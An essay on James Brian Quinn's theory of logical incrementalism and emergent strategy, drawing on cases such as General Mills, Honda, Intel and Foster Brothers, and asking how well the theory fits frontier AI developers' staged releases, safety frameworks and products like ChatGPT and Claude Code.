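# Logical incrementalism in corporate strategy and how well it fits frontier AI developers

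## How large companies form strategy, according to Quinn

Logical incrementalism is a theory of how large companies form strategy. James Brian Quinn, a professor at Dartmouth's Amos Tuck School of Business, developed it in the late 1970s from a study of ten major corporations. Strategy here means the pattern that connects a company's largest decisions, such as which markets it enters, which businesses it buys or sells, and how it organises itself. Quinn argued that executives in well-run companies rarely settle this pattern in advance. They hold a few broad goals, commit money and people in stages, and let a coherent strategy take shape as they learn. The process is incremental because executives act in steps, and Quinn called it logical because they choose those steps for reasons and work to fit them together.

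Several developers of advanced AI say they work in a similar way, releasing systems in stages, watching what happens and adjusting. The resemblance could be superficial, because an AI developer may make mistakes that nobody can undo. Quinn studied companies that made cars, copiers and breakfast cereal, and such companies can usually sell a bad acquisition or cancel a failed product. Whether the theory fits an AI developer depends on its assumptions, only some of which Quinn stated.

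### Formal planning and muddling through

In the 1960s and 1970s, formal long-range planning dominated the teaching of strategy. A planning department would set objectives several years ahead, forecast the market, compare the alternatives, recommend one and break it down into budgets. The operating divisions then carried out the plan. Quinn (1980) opened *Managing Strategic Change* with a complaint from the management writer H. Edward Wrapp that professional managers had wasted untold hours by "making a religion of formal long-range planning". Quinn's own view was milder. He accepted that planning was useful but regarded it as one piece of a larger process, as Heracleous, Wawarta and colleagues (2023) note in *Logical Incrementalism as a Path to Strategic Agility*. Planners often produced refined analysis of a particular question, but the company's overall direction came from elsewhere.

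Quinn's account of how companies form strategy started from political science. Lindblom (1959), in *The Science of "Muddling" Through*, imagined an official responsible for policy on inflation. By the textbook method, the official would list every relevant value, from full employment to the protection of small savings, and work out how much of one is worth how much of another. The official would then list all possible policies, including abolishing prices and markets, and compare them systematically to find the best. No official has the knowledge or the time for this. In practice, the official picks a fairly simple goal, such as keeping prices level, disregards most other values for the moment, and compares a few policies that differ only slightly from the present one. The official expects to correct the result later.

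Charles Lindblom called the textbook method "root" and the practical one "branch". According to *Muddling Through*, a teaching summary from the University of Utah, people using the root method settle their ends first and then look for means, while people using the branch method work out what they want as they compare concrete policies. An official using the root method must show that a policy is the best means to an agreed end, whereas one using the branch method looks for a policy that people with different ends can all accept. The argument spread well beyond government. The economist John Kay, rereading a collection of classic articles on business strategy from his student days, found that Lindblom's was the only one still widely cited.

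In Lindblom's account of government, nobody is in overall charge. Agencies, legislators and interest groups each respond to the problem in front of them and adjust to one another, and policy is whatever results. In a later book with David Braybrooke, he called this "disjointed incrementalism". Quinn also saw strategy forming in small steps, but argued that in a corporation the chief executive and a small team can see across the parts and steer the steps on purpose. The publisher's summary of *Managing Strategic Change* describes the approach as "a sort of purposeful 'muddling'".

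### The study of ten corporations

Quinn reported the study in three articles in the *Sloan Management Review* and then in a book. The first article, published in 1977, covered how executives set goals. *Strategic Change* (Quinn, 1978) named the theory, and *Managing Strategic Change* (Quinn, 1980) described the steps that executives take. The book, *Strategies for Change* (Quinn, 1980), combined this material and added a chapter on how formal planning systems fit in.

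Quinn studied how large companies had changed their strategic direction. He interviewed chief executives and other senior people who had taken part in each change, then wrote it up as a case history. The companies included General Motors, Xerox and General Mills. He also issued some of the histories as separate cases through the Tuck School, including one on Xerox and one on General Motors' decision to make its cars smaller. He found that executives had formed their strategies mostly outside the formal planning process, piece by piece, and with close attention to internal politics.

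Quinn's study is good evidence of how experienced executives understood their own work, but weaker evidence that logical incrementalism causes success. Quinn chose large, successful companies, so his sample left out firms that moved in small steps and failed. The study also relies on recollection, and an executive looking back on a change that went well may remember more purpose in it than there was. The management scholar Gerry Johnson warned that managers who say they follow logical incrementalism do not necessarily practise it.

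In the notes to *Managing Strategic Change*, Quinn also limited his findings to large organisations and to strategic change managed "in an ordinary way". He left out crisis management, even though a crisis had occurred at some stage of almost every strategy he investigated, so the study is little help in judging how the method performs in an emergency.

Later research supports part of Quinn's account. Heracleous and colleagues studied six decades of NASA's history through 70 formal interviews and more than 1,500 pages of documents, and turned to Quinn's theory only after the history surprised them. NASA had moved from a closed hierarchy in the 1960s to partnerships with other countries' agencies, and then to a network of commercial suppliers. Each large shift came about through small changes that people tested in one part of the agency and extended elsewhere once they worked. For instance,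 NASA had the European Space Agency develop the Spacelab orbital laboratory, which saved about $1 billion compared with building its own. This history is a counterexample to the common objection that small steps can never add up to radical change. It doesn't resolve the selection problem, however, because NASA is also an organisation that survived.

### From a vague concern to a formal commitment

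Quinn described a sequence of steps but insisted that executives overlap them, skip some and go back. An executive quoted in *Managing Strategic Change* said, "Typically you start with general concerns, vaguely felt."

The sequence begins when someone senses a need. In Quinn's cases the earliest signs seldom came through the company's reporting systems. Managers at each level filter what they pass upward, and a reporting system picks up only what its designers thought to measure. Effective executives therefore kept their own networks of contacts inside and outside the company, and paid attention to anomalies they could not yet explain. Often an outside event, which Quinn called a "precipitating event", then forced the company to respond before it had a full strategy.

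Next the executives build awareness. They commission studies, ask awkward questions, talk to people outside the usual channels and collect options. They avoid backing any one answer or making commitments they could not undo. Quinn argued that holding back prevents what he called premature closure. It also gets leaders better information, because once a chief executive is known to favour a solution, subordinates may bend their evidence toward it without meaning to. He cited the organisational psychologist Chris Argyris, who observed that when a president introduced major decisions from the top, discussion became less open and commitment less complete, even when the executives assured the president otherwise.

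Ideas at this point are vague, and good executives tolerate that. They keep early statements of the goal general, partly because a precise goal gives opponents something to organise against. Meanwhile, they may take a few highly visible symbolic actions to show the thousands of employees they could never brief in person that something is changing.

Executives next try partial solutions and trial projects. People in a company who would fight over a complete change of direction will often agree to a small programme. Executives float proposals to see how people respond, and they let small groups of enthusiasts develop ideas on a limited scale. They also learn from each project how customers, competitors and regulators react, which they could not have learned from study alone. Quinn listed this "interactive learning" between a company and its surroundings among the main reasons for moving incrementally.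 As results come in, executives may find that solutions to seemingly unrelated problems fit together.

While the trials run, executives widen support. They set up committees and task forces, hold retreats, persuade the doubtful, and co-opt or neutralise the opponents they cannot persuade. Quinn openly acknowledged the political motive for this, but he also described a practical one. Those who know a problem in the most detail are often the ones who will have to carry out the decision, so involving them early improves the decision and gives them a stake in it. If they have no stake, they may merely comply, and a leader may mistake that for commitment.

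Quinn divided a company's strategic work into "subsystems", including diversification, reorganisation and relations with government and other outsiders. Each has its own lead times and natural order. An acquisition depends on when a suitable company comes up for sale and how well the buyer has learned the industry by then. A reorganisation has to wait until the right people are available to run the new units, and it can unsettle every other project if it comes at a bad moment. Dealings with government follow legislative calendars and rest on trust that may take years to build. An executive who forced all of these into one annual plan would make some decisions before the facts were known and others after the opportunity had passed. Instead, the executive can keep the whole pattern in mind and check each decision against the rest as it falls due.

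Since nobody can predict the exact form or timing of threats and opportunities, Quinn advised executives to build flexibility into the company. He recommended spare resources, people ready to champion an opportunity when it appears, and a short chain of decision-making between those people and top management. Some of this looks wasteful in a normal year, but it becomes useful when events move faster than the budget cycle.

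Leaders use their authority to fix one formulation of the strategy only late in the process, once they have enough information and agreement. They then write it into goals, budgets and plans. By that time, parts of the strategy are already operating. The executives Quinn studied began to challenge the new consensus almost at once, in case it became an obstacle to further change.

This sequence can be read in two ways. Either the executives do not know where they are going and learn it step by step, or they know quite well and use the steps to get a reluctant organisation to follow. Quinn thought that successful executives did both, promoting a vision that was itself still changing. But the two readings imply different responses when a trial gives a bad result. An executive who is learning will sometimes reverse course, while one who is manoeuvring will wait or find another route to the same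 place.

### General Mills changes direction

General Mills began as a flour miller and moved early into packaged food. The company history *General Mills Inc* records the baking mix Bisquick in 1931, the cereal Kix in 1937 and Cheerioats, later Cheerios, in 1941. By the 1960s the domestic food market was mature and flour was a poor business. The company's president, Edwin Rawlings, a retired Air Force general, closed about half of its flour mills in the mid-1960s. The company clearly needed something new, but it was not yet clear what that would be.

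General Mills began its move into toys in 1965 by buying the maker of the modelling compound Play-Doh, a small purchase by its standards. It then bought larger toy companies. It made these purchases before it had any agreed statement of what sort of company it meant to become.

James McFarland, who took over as chief executive of General Mills in the late 1960s, said that his job was to take a very good company and move it to greatness. He took about 35 of his top managers on a three-day retreat and had them define greatness. On the first day they agreed on broad financial goals, then split into small groups to ask what makes a company great in the eyes of stockholders, employees, suppliers and the public. On the second day they measured General Mills against their answers, and on the third they discussed how to close the gap. In Quinn's terms, the retreat built awareness, gathered knowledge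 from the people who ran the businesses, and gave them a share in whatever came next. The goal stayed broad enough for all of them to support.

Over the following years, managers surveyed possible fields and entered some of them through acquisitions, gradually gaining what Quinn called a "comfort level" with each field. The Origin Archive's *General Mills Transformation* lists the results: the toy makers Kenner and Parker Brothers, the clothing businesses Izod and Eddie Bauer, and the restaurant chains Red Lobster and Olive Garden. The company also sold businesses. It began with separate purchases and adopted a formal strategy of acquisition and divestment after much of the practice was in place.

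The case fits Quinn's sequence closely, but it does not show that the sequence led to a good strategy. Many large American companies diversified in the same years, so General Mills may have been following a fashion as much as learning from its own trials. Quinn's book also appeared in 1980, before General Mills spun off its toy and fashion companies in 1985 and its restaurants in 1995. The spin-offs could count as a failure of the strategy, or as the method working over a longer period, since the company had kept the ability to get out and came through in good health. Either way, much depended on General Mills being able to dispose of businesses such as its toy company.

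### Five conditions for the method to work

We can infer from these steps, and from Quinn's reasons for them, what a company and its surroundings must be like for logical incrementalism to succeed.

1. Leaders keep goals broad on purpose. Quinn says this outright. Executives hold early goals vague and commitments tentative until they have the information and the agreement to be precise. The purpose matters, because a goal can also be vague when leaders have failed to think about it or want to avoid being held to it.

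2. The company can reverse its steps. Quinn states this for the early stages, where he has executives steer clear of irreversible commitments. For the later stages he only implies it, but a trial project is a trial only if the company can end it. The same premise underlies Lindblom's theory. *Assessing incrementalism*, a reappraisal of Lindblom's article, counts among its five basic assumptions that governments can remedy and reverse decisions they make incrementally. Reversal is a matter of degree: General Mills could dispose of Parker Brothers, though it could not recover the years its managers had spent on toys.

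3. Feedback arrives before the next step. Quinn states that executives move in steps in order to learn from the responses of the outside world. The point about timing is implied. If a company must commit to its second step before it sees the results of its first, the two steps contain no more learning than one large step would. Feedback also has to be about the thing that matters. Good sales figures for a toy say nothing about whether the toy is safe.

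4. Leaders fit the parts together. This is the condition Quinn states most forcefully, and it separates him from Lindblom. Someone must hold the acquisitions, the reorganisations and the outside relations in one view and have the authority to adjust them. Where no one does, the company has a series of steps without a strategy.

5. The firm survives its errors. Quinn leaves this one implied. He recommends spare resources, and Heracleous and colleagues include among the advantages he saw in incrementalism that a company avoids serious strategic errors from over-committing. Both points assume that a small step can cause only a small loss. The selection of successful companies hid the assumption from view, because every company in the study had lived through its mistakes.

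A simple calculation illustrates the fifth condition. Suppose each step carries an independent chance *p* of ruining the company. The chance of surviving *n* steps is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so a company that takes fifty steps with a 1% risk each has about a 60% chance of surviving them all. Dividing a risky course into smaller steps helps if the risk shrinks along with the step, or if an early warning lets the company stop. Otherwise, each additional step increases the total risk of ruin.

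Whether a decision can be reversed also doesn't determine whether the company will survive it. Rawlings could not easily have reopened a dismantled flour mill, but closing it put nothing else at risk. A company might be able to withdraw a dangerous product within a day, yet that day could be enough to destroy the company. Survival of the firm was the natural measure for Quinn because the companies he studied bore most of the consequences of their own strategic errors. It is less complete when a company's mistake could mainly harm other people.

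### Frontier AI developers

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Training a model takes weeks or months on many thousands of specialised chips, which the developer must buy or reserve well ahead. The process adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Developers can forecast some aspects of a model's performance before training, but they learn much of what it can do, including any dangerous capabilities, by testing the finished model and watching people use it.

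How a developer releases a model affects whether it can later reverse that decision. Most of the leading companies keep the weights on their own computers and let customers use the model over the internet. They can then limit who has access, add filters or withdraw the model. A developer that publishes the weights gives up that control, because anyone with a copy can keep running and modifying the model. Theft of the weights has the same effect. Even a developer that withdraws a model cannot undo what users have already done with it.

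Iterative deployment means releasing successive AI systems in stages to learn from their use and let society adapt. OpenAI is the company most closely associated with the term. A developer might give a model to outside testers first, then to a limited group of customers, then to the public. It might also release a weaker model before a stronger one. The practice resembles Quinn's trial projects and relies on the same assumption that problems will show up while they are still small.

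A safety framework is a developer's published policy linking what its models can do to the safeguards it will apply. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. These frameworks center on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards or a decision about whether to proceed. A typical threshold is the ability to give substantial help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. The developer tests its models for these abilities, and if a model reaches a threshold, the developer is supposed to have matching protections in place, such as filters against misuse and tighter security around the model's weights. By adopting such a framework, a developer commits to part of its response before the evidence arrives, which Quinn's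 executives took care to avoid.

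## Honda's motorcycles, Intel's memory chips and ChatGPT: strategies that emerged without a plan

The executives Quinn studied had no full plan, but they still guided their companies' strategy. In some companies, a strategy has formed while senior managers were pursuing something else, and they recognised it only once it was working. Management scholars call this an emergent strategy. Their standard examples are Honda's entry into the American motorcycle market and Intel's exit from memory chips, though they have argued over the Honda case since the 1980s.

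### Two accounts of Honda in America

In 1959 British manufacturers held 49% of the American market for imported motorcycles. By 1966 Honda alone had 63% of the entire market, according to Mintzberg, Ahlstrand and Lampel (2020) in *Strategy Safari*. The British industry never recovered, and in the mid-1970s the British government hired the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) to explain what the Japanese had done and identify Britain's remaining options.

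BCG's 1975 report attributed Honda's success to low costs. Japanese manufacturers had built small motorcycles in huge numbers for their home market in the 1950s. BCG held that the cost of each machine falls as a company's total output to date grows, a relationship it called the experience curve. Low costs let the Japanese enter America with small, cheap machines and then move up to larger ones, while the British withdrew from each class of motorcycle as it became unprofitable. But as Mair (1999) points out in *Learning from Japan?*, BCG had no figures for Honda's costs and inferred them from falling prices. Its analysts also concentrated on the late 1960s and early 1970s and gave Honda's first years in America only two short passages. Writers of business-school cases later expanded these into the story of a company carrying out a clear plan.

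Richard Pascale, an American management scholar, went to Japan to interview the managers who had opened Honda's American business, and published their account in 1984. They told him they had "no strategy other than the idea of seeing if we could sell something". They set up in Los Angeles just as the 1959 selling season was ending. Japan's Ministry of Finance, which rationed foreign currency, had let Honda invest only $250,000, at most $110,000 of it in cash. Two of the managers slept on the floor of a rented apartment, and they stacked the motorcycles in the warehouse by hand. The Super Cub, a 50cc machine that was selling in Japan faster than Honda could make it, made up a quarter of their stock, but they focused on three larger models because Americans seemed to want big motorcycles.

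Then the larger machines began to break down, because Americans rode them farther and faster than Japanese customers did. The managers had been running errands around the city on Super Cubs, and people noticed, including a buyer from Sears. The managers had held back the small bikes for fear of harming Honda's image among leather-jacketed enthusiasts. Now they had little choice but to sell them, and sales took off. Even the slogan "You meet the nicest people on a Honda" came from an undergraduate's class project, and Honda adopted it when sales were already climbing. Pascale concluded that Honda's real strength was how quickly its people responded to surprises.

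Pascale's version also has gaps. Mair cites a history of the company in which Takeo Fujisawa, Honda's business chief, planned from the outset to compete seriously in America with the Super Cub. Honda's own account also describes setting up its American subsidiary as a deliberate choice. Fujisawa had built the company's dealer network in Japan and distrusted outside distributors because he expected them to put their own interests first. Pascale's story also ends before the slump of 1966, when Honda's monthly American sales fell from an average of 20,000 to 8,000, and at one point to 2,000, which left it with 300,000 unsold machines and close to bankruptcy. It recovered by selling larger motorcycles, as its managers had originally expected to do.

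Quinn's 1991 teaching case on Honda relied heavily on Pascale. Mair found several errors in it, including a claim that Honda's production workers designed their own equipment, when a specialist subsidiary did most of that work. Kay (2004) thinks only a naive reader would accept either account of Honda in full, because success mixes luck with judgement and nobody can separate them afterwards. Some of Honda's luck and judgement can be separated, though. Honda had deliberately developed the Super Cub, the factory that made it cheaply and the direct sales operation, but its managers did not foresee which product would sell first, or to whom.

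### Goold and Mintzberg on the use of each account

Henry Mintzberg, a management scholar at McGill University, used Pascale's story in 1990 to attack the idea that leaders should design a strategy fully before acting on it. Michael Goold replied in 1992, disclosing that he had co-written the BCG report. He said the report was meant to help a British industry in crisis decide what to do next, not to record Honda's history. He argued that advice to try something and learn from it would have irritated managers who had neither the time nor the money for repeated failures. An analysis of why Honda's position was so strong, in his view, could at least help them judge which strategies might work.

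Mintzberg answered that BCG had misled its readers about how companies reach such a position. Honda's managers used their cost advantage only after they had learned which product Americans would buy, and BCG's analysts had left out that learning. He also doubted that anyone could identify the failures beforehand. To show that the report had not helped, Mintzberg printed figures showing that British motorcycle exports to America collapsed after 1975 while Japanese exports rose sharply. Mair fairly objects that the industry was already near collapse and might have failed whatever its consultants wrote. Goold conceded that BCG had found no workable strategy, and he ended by calling himself a synthesiser, someone who thinks analysis can test options but seldom produces them.

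Mintzberg and Goold both had a point, because they were answering different questions. Mintzberg asked how a company finds a strategy, and Goold asked how it chooses one when a wrong choice would put it out of business. Learning by trial, like Quinn's method, requires a company that can survive its errors. Honda could in 1959, partly by accident, because the Ministry of Finance had capped what it could lose in America and the Super Cub was earning money at home. The British manufacturers might have been able to experiment that safely in 1960, but by 1975 they could not.

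### How Intel left memory chips

Intel's change of business is better documented, largely by Robert Burgelman of Stanford. *Progress model of strategic business exit* (Burgelman, 1996) traced what managers at each level did as Intel left the market for dynamic random access memory (DRAM), the chips that hold a computer's working data. Intel had invented DRAM, and its people had long seen the company as "the DRAM company", according to *Intel Corporation (C) Strategy for the 1990's* (Burgelman, 1991). The microprocessor, the chip that carries out a computer's instructions, began as a side job in 1969, when the Japanese calculator maker Busicom ordered a set of custom chips and Intel's engineers proposed a general-purpose processor instead.

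Intel's factories could start only a limited number of silicon wafers each month, and production planners divided them among products according to the margin each product earned per wafer. For example, if a wafer could yield either 200 good memory chips, each earning $1 above its cost, or 100 processors, each earning $8, it would earn $200 as memory or $800 as processors. A planner following the rule would assign the wafer to processors for as long as customers wanted more of them, without needing an opinion about what kind of company Intel should be.

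Rumelt explains in *Intel's Fall From Grace* that Japanese memory manufacturers ran more automated plants and controlled their processes more tightly, so they threw away fewer chips from each wafer and could sell at lower prices. As this competition shrank Intel's margins on memory, the company's planners gave more of its manufacturing capacity to microprocessors and other profitable chips. Intel's share of the DRAM market fell from more than 80% in 1974 to about 1% in 1984.

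Top management had not decided on any of this. At the end of 1984 it was still debating whether to leave the memory business (Burgelman, 2005, *Intel Corporation (A) The DRAM Decision*). Intel kept spending a large share of its research budget on memory, partly because executives believed that the company learned the manufacturing techniques it needed for its other products by making memory chips. In 1985, by his own later account, Intel's president, Andrew Grove, asked the chief executive, Gordon Moore, what a successor would do if the board threw them out. Moore said that a newcomer would leave the memory business, and Grove suggested that they do it themselves. Even after that, Grove admitted, he let the memory group keep developing a product that he had no plan to sell.

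Intel's leaders deserve some of the credit because they had set up the rule and let planners keep applying it when it went against the business they cared about most. But the rule's purpose was to earn a good return from scarce factories, and the change of business was a side effect. By Quinn's standard, the weak point was coordination. Planners acted on monthly feedback, while the company's leaders let manufacturing and research work toward conflicting goals for several years. Intel survived the delay because it had a second business that was already profitable and growing. A rule based on current margins could also have done harm, since it would deny factory space to any promising product that did not yet earn much.

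### Deliberate and emergent strategy

The usual terms for these differences come from *Of strategies, deliberate and emergent* (Mintzberg and Waters, 1985). An intended strategy is what leaders mean the company to do, and a realised strategy is the pattern in what it does. A realised strategy is deliberate to the extent that the company carries out what its leaders intended, and emergent to the extent that the pattern formed without anyone intending it, or despite other intentions. Intentions that come to nothing are unrealised strategies.

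Hardly any strategy is purely deliberate or purely emergent. In a perfectly deliberate strategy, leaders would have precise intentions, everyone in the organisation would share them, and no outside force would interfere. In a perfectly emergent one, people would act consistently over time without any shared intention. Mintzberg and Waters placed eight types of strategy between these extremes, ordered roughly from most deliberate to most emergent.

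| Type | How the strategy forms |
|---|---|
| Planned | Leaders set precise goals and enforce them through budgets and controls |
| Entrepreneurial | One leader pursues a personal vision and can change it at will |
| Ideological | Members share a vision and hold one another to it |
| Umbrella | Leaders set boundaries, and others decide what to do within them |
| Process | Leaders control how people make strategy, and others decide its content |
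| Unconnected | One part of the organisation follows a pattern of its own |
| Consensus | People adjust to one another until their actions converge |
| Imposed | An outside party or event forces a pattern on the organisation |

Leaders use an umbrella strategy when they cannot control every action or cannot know enough to choose it. They set broad limits, such as selling only high-quality products or only products based on a certain technology, and let other people find out which ones succeed, so the overall direction is deliberate but the particular products are emergent. When someone eventually goes outside the limits, the leaders can stop the venture, leave it alone for a while to see what happens, or widen the limits to include it. Honda's managers in Los Angeles widened theirs when they agreed to sell the small bikes.

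In a process strategy, leaders influence results through the people they hire, the units they create and the rules for funding those units. A conglomerate's head office does this when it appoints division heads and lets them choose their divisions' markets. Intel's leaders did it with their rule for allocating wafers, although they did not see where the process was heading.

Quinn's account is close to the umbrella type, but his executives do more of the work themselves. They leave the goal broad, let proposals come up from below, then choose among the results and fit them together. Mintzberg and colleagues place Quinn between scholars who see strategy as collective learning and those who see it as design by the people in charge. They object that he kept the top team as the architect and gave everyone else a minor role. Under his theory, executives who sensed a need should have started the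 shift at Intel, but production planners had been carrying it out for years.

The types can also describe stages of a single strategy. Mintzberg and Westley (1992), in *Cycles of Organizational Change*, suggest that change begins with learning, which may start anywhere in an organisation. Leaders then turn scattered discoveries into a common vision, and planners work out the consequences for jobs, budgets and facilities. In this sequence, an emergent strategy becomes deliberate once leaders recognise it.

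More recent research has moved away from classifying strategies as either deliberate or emergent. In *Strategy processes and practices*, Burgelman, Floyd and colleagues (2018) treat realised strategy as both, a continuous stream of activity that people occasionally interrupt with retreats, reviews and other attempts to plan. The strategy a company has already realised shapes what its managers discuss at the next retreat, and their discussion may or may not change what the company does. In the same journal issue, Mirabeau, Maguire and Hardy present a method for tracking strategies over time. They add a sixth category to Mintzberg and Waters's list, ephemeral strategy, which covers patterns that appear and then fade and that histories of successful companies usually omit.

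Burgelman and colleagues also describe a study of three decades at the Italian design company Alessi. The owner repeatedly retold the story of the firm's transformation, emphasizing some parts of its past and playing down others to suit its current direction. A company's account of its strategy, whether it features a brilliant plan or a lucky accident, is therefore partly a tool for carrying out that strategy.

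### ChatGPT and Claude Code

OpenAI's early plans looked little like its later business. In 2016 its leaders published a list of technical goals that included a household robot, an agent that could understand language, and a single agent that could master many games. The language models that made the company famous began as a small line of research, much of it by one employee, Alec Radford. The models improved as they grew, so OpenAI's leaders put more people and computing power behind them. In 2020 its researchers showed that a language model's prediction errors fall smoothly as developers increase its size, training data and computing power.

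From then on, OpenAI scaled up training deliberately. Its leaders stated the intention, raised money for it and carried it out, with GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-4 in 2023. Along the way, OpenAI disbanded its robotics team and did not build the household robot. The most deliberate part of its strategy had emerged from an experiment a few years earlier, much as Mintzberg and Westley describe.

In 2019 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that the company had no idea how it might one day earn revenue. He had told investors that OpenAI would build a generally intelligent system and then ask it how to make money. In 2020 the company began selling software developers access to its models. ChatGPT followed on November 30, 2022, as a free "research preview" meant to gather feedback on the system's strengths and weaknesses. Executives also wanted to release a chatbot before their rivals did.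 ChatGPT ran on a close relative of models that developers could already pay to use. OpenAI had trained it further for conversation and added a simple web page to type into. Employees expected modest interest, but a million people signed up within five days.

OpenAI responded to demand for ChatGPT much as Honda had to demand for the Super Cub, by deliberately managing a consumer business that hardly anyone had planned. It introduced a $20 monthly subscription in February 2023 and a version for large companies that August. By October 2025, more than 800 million people were using ChatGPT every week.

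The launch meets most of the conditions for Quinn's method. OpenAI's goal was broad, the trial was cheap, and information about demand arrived within days, although information about the effects on schools or lonely users took much longer. The trial was only partly reversible, because OpenAI could have taken the web page down at any time but could not have undone the race it set off with competitors. Within about ten weeks, Google had announced a rival chatbot and Microsoft had added one to its search engine.

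Claude Code is a coding agent, a program in which an AI model reads a software project, edits files, runs commands and checks the results. Boris Cherny, an engineer, built the first version in late 2024, soon after joining Anthropic, while trying out what the company's model could do from a computer's command line. One early prototype could tell him what music he was playing. The tool became useful once he let it read and change files, and it spread quickly among Anthropic's engineers. The company considered keeping it internal as an advantage over competitors, but released it as a research preview in February 2025 and made it generally available in May. By that November, customers were paying for it at a rate of more than $1 billion a year.

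The emergent part was narrower here. Anthropic's leaders already intended to train highly capable models and sell them mainly to businesses, and its models were already popular among programmers who used them through other companies' tools. Cherny also worked in a small group that Anthropic had set up to try out product ideas. In Mintzberg and Waters's terms, leaders had provided an umbrella strategy and part of a process strategy, and an engineer found the product. The trial fits Quinn's account better than ChatGPT does, because Anthropic tested the tool on its own staff, who could report faults the same day, and its executives then decided separately whether to sell it.

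Both origin stories come mainly from people who took part, so they call for the same caution that Mair applied to Honda's. People like to recall an accidental success, and it makes a company look inventive rather than calculating. The company's earlier commitments are less appealing to recount but usually easier to check. OpenAI had spent years and large sums on the models behind ChatGPT, just as Honda had developed the Super Cub and built a factory to make it before anyone rode one in Los Angeles.

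### Judging a company by its stated plan

An outsider who read OpenAI's public statements in 2021 could have predicted larger models, but probably not that a chatbot would become the company's main business. Leaders must commit money, chips and staff to a large training run well in advance, so they have to plan it and persuade investors to pay for it. Once the model is finished, a small team can build a product on it in weeks. Stated plans are therefore better evidence of what a developer will train than of what it will sell or who will use it.

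Outsiders can also make BCG's mistake of reading a plan back into a success. OpenAI forecast demand for ChatGPT poorly, but someone who sees hundreds of millions of people using it may assume that the company set out to win the consumer market, and then expect it to foresee the consequences equally well. The poor demand forecasts are a reason to doubt that OpenAI could forecast the product's social effects much better.

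Intel's history suggests judging a company's strategy by how it allocates its scarcest resource. Intel's executives in 1983 still talked as if it were a memory company, but its monthly allocation of wafers pointed to microprocessors. An AI developer's nearest equivalent is computing power, which it has to divide among training new models, serving customers and research, including on safety. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that it had sometimes struggled to get the computing power it needed. OpenAI dissolved the team that month. Developers rarely publish how they divide their computing power, so outsiders usually learn about it late and from former employees.

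## The menswear retailer that adjusted step by step and fell behind

Managers at Foster Brothers, a British menswear chain, changed course in small steps, but they based every step on the same beliefs about their customers, and the chain fell behind. Nothing corrected them as Intel's production planners had corrected its course, by moving factory capacity away from memory chips while executives still thought of Intel as a memory company. Gerry Johnson used the chain's history to argue that step-by-step change often involves much less learning than Quinn supposed.

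### Foster Brothers and the "working lad"

Foster Brothers sold cheap ready-to-wear clothes to men and boys on low incomes. The company grew largely by buying other chains and had 400 menswear shops by 1985, according to Building Our Past's company history, *Foster Brothers* (2021). Between 1968 and 1973, the share of its clothing made in Britain fell from 80% to 45% as its buyers turned to suppliers in Hong Kong and elsewhere overseas.

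This approach worked very well in the 1970s, partly because the tailoring chains that competed with Foster Brothers were struggling to change their own strategies. Then rival retailers revived in the early 1980s, and Foster Brothers' profits fell sharply. Its managers decided that the company had to become more fashionable. Johnson describes their response in *Managing Strategic Change*, a 1992 article with the same title as Quinn's. They copied fashionable clothes from British boutiques, had suppliers in the Far East make cheaper versions, and sent these through the usual low-cost distribution system to undercut competitors. They did little to change the look of the shops, the service or the basic quality of the clothes.

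Each part of this response made sense for a company that was good at buying cheaply in bulk. But the managers treated a change in what customers wanted as a problem for the buying department. When market research suggested otherwise, they reinterpreted it to fit what they already believed about the trade. Their stock-control system may not have helped either. From 1968, head office scanned a tag from every garment sold. Buyers could use this data to see which of their purchases had sold, but it gave them no information about clothes they had never stocked or customers who had stopped coming in.

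The research began with Johnson's doctorate. In *The process of strategic change*, Johnson (1984) reconstructed thirteen years of one firm's strategy from long interviews with its managers in 1980 and 1983, which he compared with interviews at two other companies. Interviewing at two dates gave him some protection against hindsight. He was also studying a company in difficulty, whereas Quinn had mostly heard from executives explaining a success.

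In the mid to late 1980s the retailer's managers also audited their own culture. They wrote that they sold to "the working lad's market", that volume was vital, and that "we sell what we buy". Johnson pointed out that nobody had mentioned service or the atmosphere of the shops.

### How shared beliefs resist bad news

Johnson calls beliefs like these a paradigm, the assumptions about a company and its surroundings that its managers share and take for granted. Managers use it to interpret confusing signals and choose a response. They need one because nobody can rethink a whole business every time a problem comes up, and because the assumptions often contain real knowledge, as they did at Foster Brothers, which was good at buying.

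When results contradict the paradigm, managers usually first try to carry out the existing strategy better, for instance by tightening controls. If that fails, they change the strategy in a way that still fits the paradigm, as Foster Brothers did with its cheap fashion range. They seldom question the paradigm itself until this second attempt has plainly failed too.

Part of the reason is that people give more weight to evidence that supports what they believe and tend to fit a new situation to one they remember. Johnson also stresses that a company's daily life protects its paradigm. He drew this as a "cultural web" of power, organisation, controls, routines, stories and symbols, and Foster Brothers had examples of each.

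The chairman, whom people addressed as "Sir", held power along with long-serving insiders, including the buying executives. Buyers and shop managers worked in separate departments that reported upward, so a shop manager who saw a customer leave empty-handed had no easy way to reach the buyer who had chosen the clothes. Head office watched margins closely, and spending more on the shops would have raised costs long before it brought any benefit. Induction helped to make new recruits "Fosterized", as the managers put it. People told stories about great buying deals of the past, and about "the Mafia", a group of insiders who had forced out newcomers with other ideas. The directors had a separate corridor, which reminded everyone who was in charge. Anyone who questioned the reliance on buying was therefore questioning the standing of the people who decided promotions.

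Johnson found the same resistance at a regional newspaper that was losing ground to free papers. Advertising was its main source of revenue, and some younger managers suggested running it chiefly as an advertising medium. Their seniors set the idea aside because they saw themselves as being in the newspaper business.

### Drift, flux and forced change

Johnson (1988), in *Rethinking incrementalism*, used a long-term study to reconsider how strategies develop in small steps. He called the danger strategic drift, a widening gap between a firm's gradually changing strategy and its faster-changing environment.

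A made-up example shows why managers can miss strategic drift. Suppose customers' tastes move five units a year and the company moves three in the same direction, so the gap grows by two units a year. If customers tolerate a gap of ten units before they shop elsewhere, sales will hold up for five years, and in each of those years managers can truthfully report that they are modernising. By the time sales fall, the company is ten units behind and has never moved fast enough to keep pace. Real drift can be harder to spot, because a company is often good at the kind of change it is making, and profits may rise for a while.

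Once performance has clearly suffered, the company enters what Johnson calls flux. People agree that something is wrong but disagree about what to do, and defenders of the old strategy point to its past success. Performance may get worse while they argue. If the company survives, radical change tends to follow, often under new leaders from outside or after a takeover.

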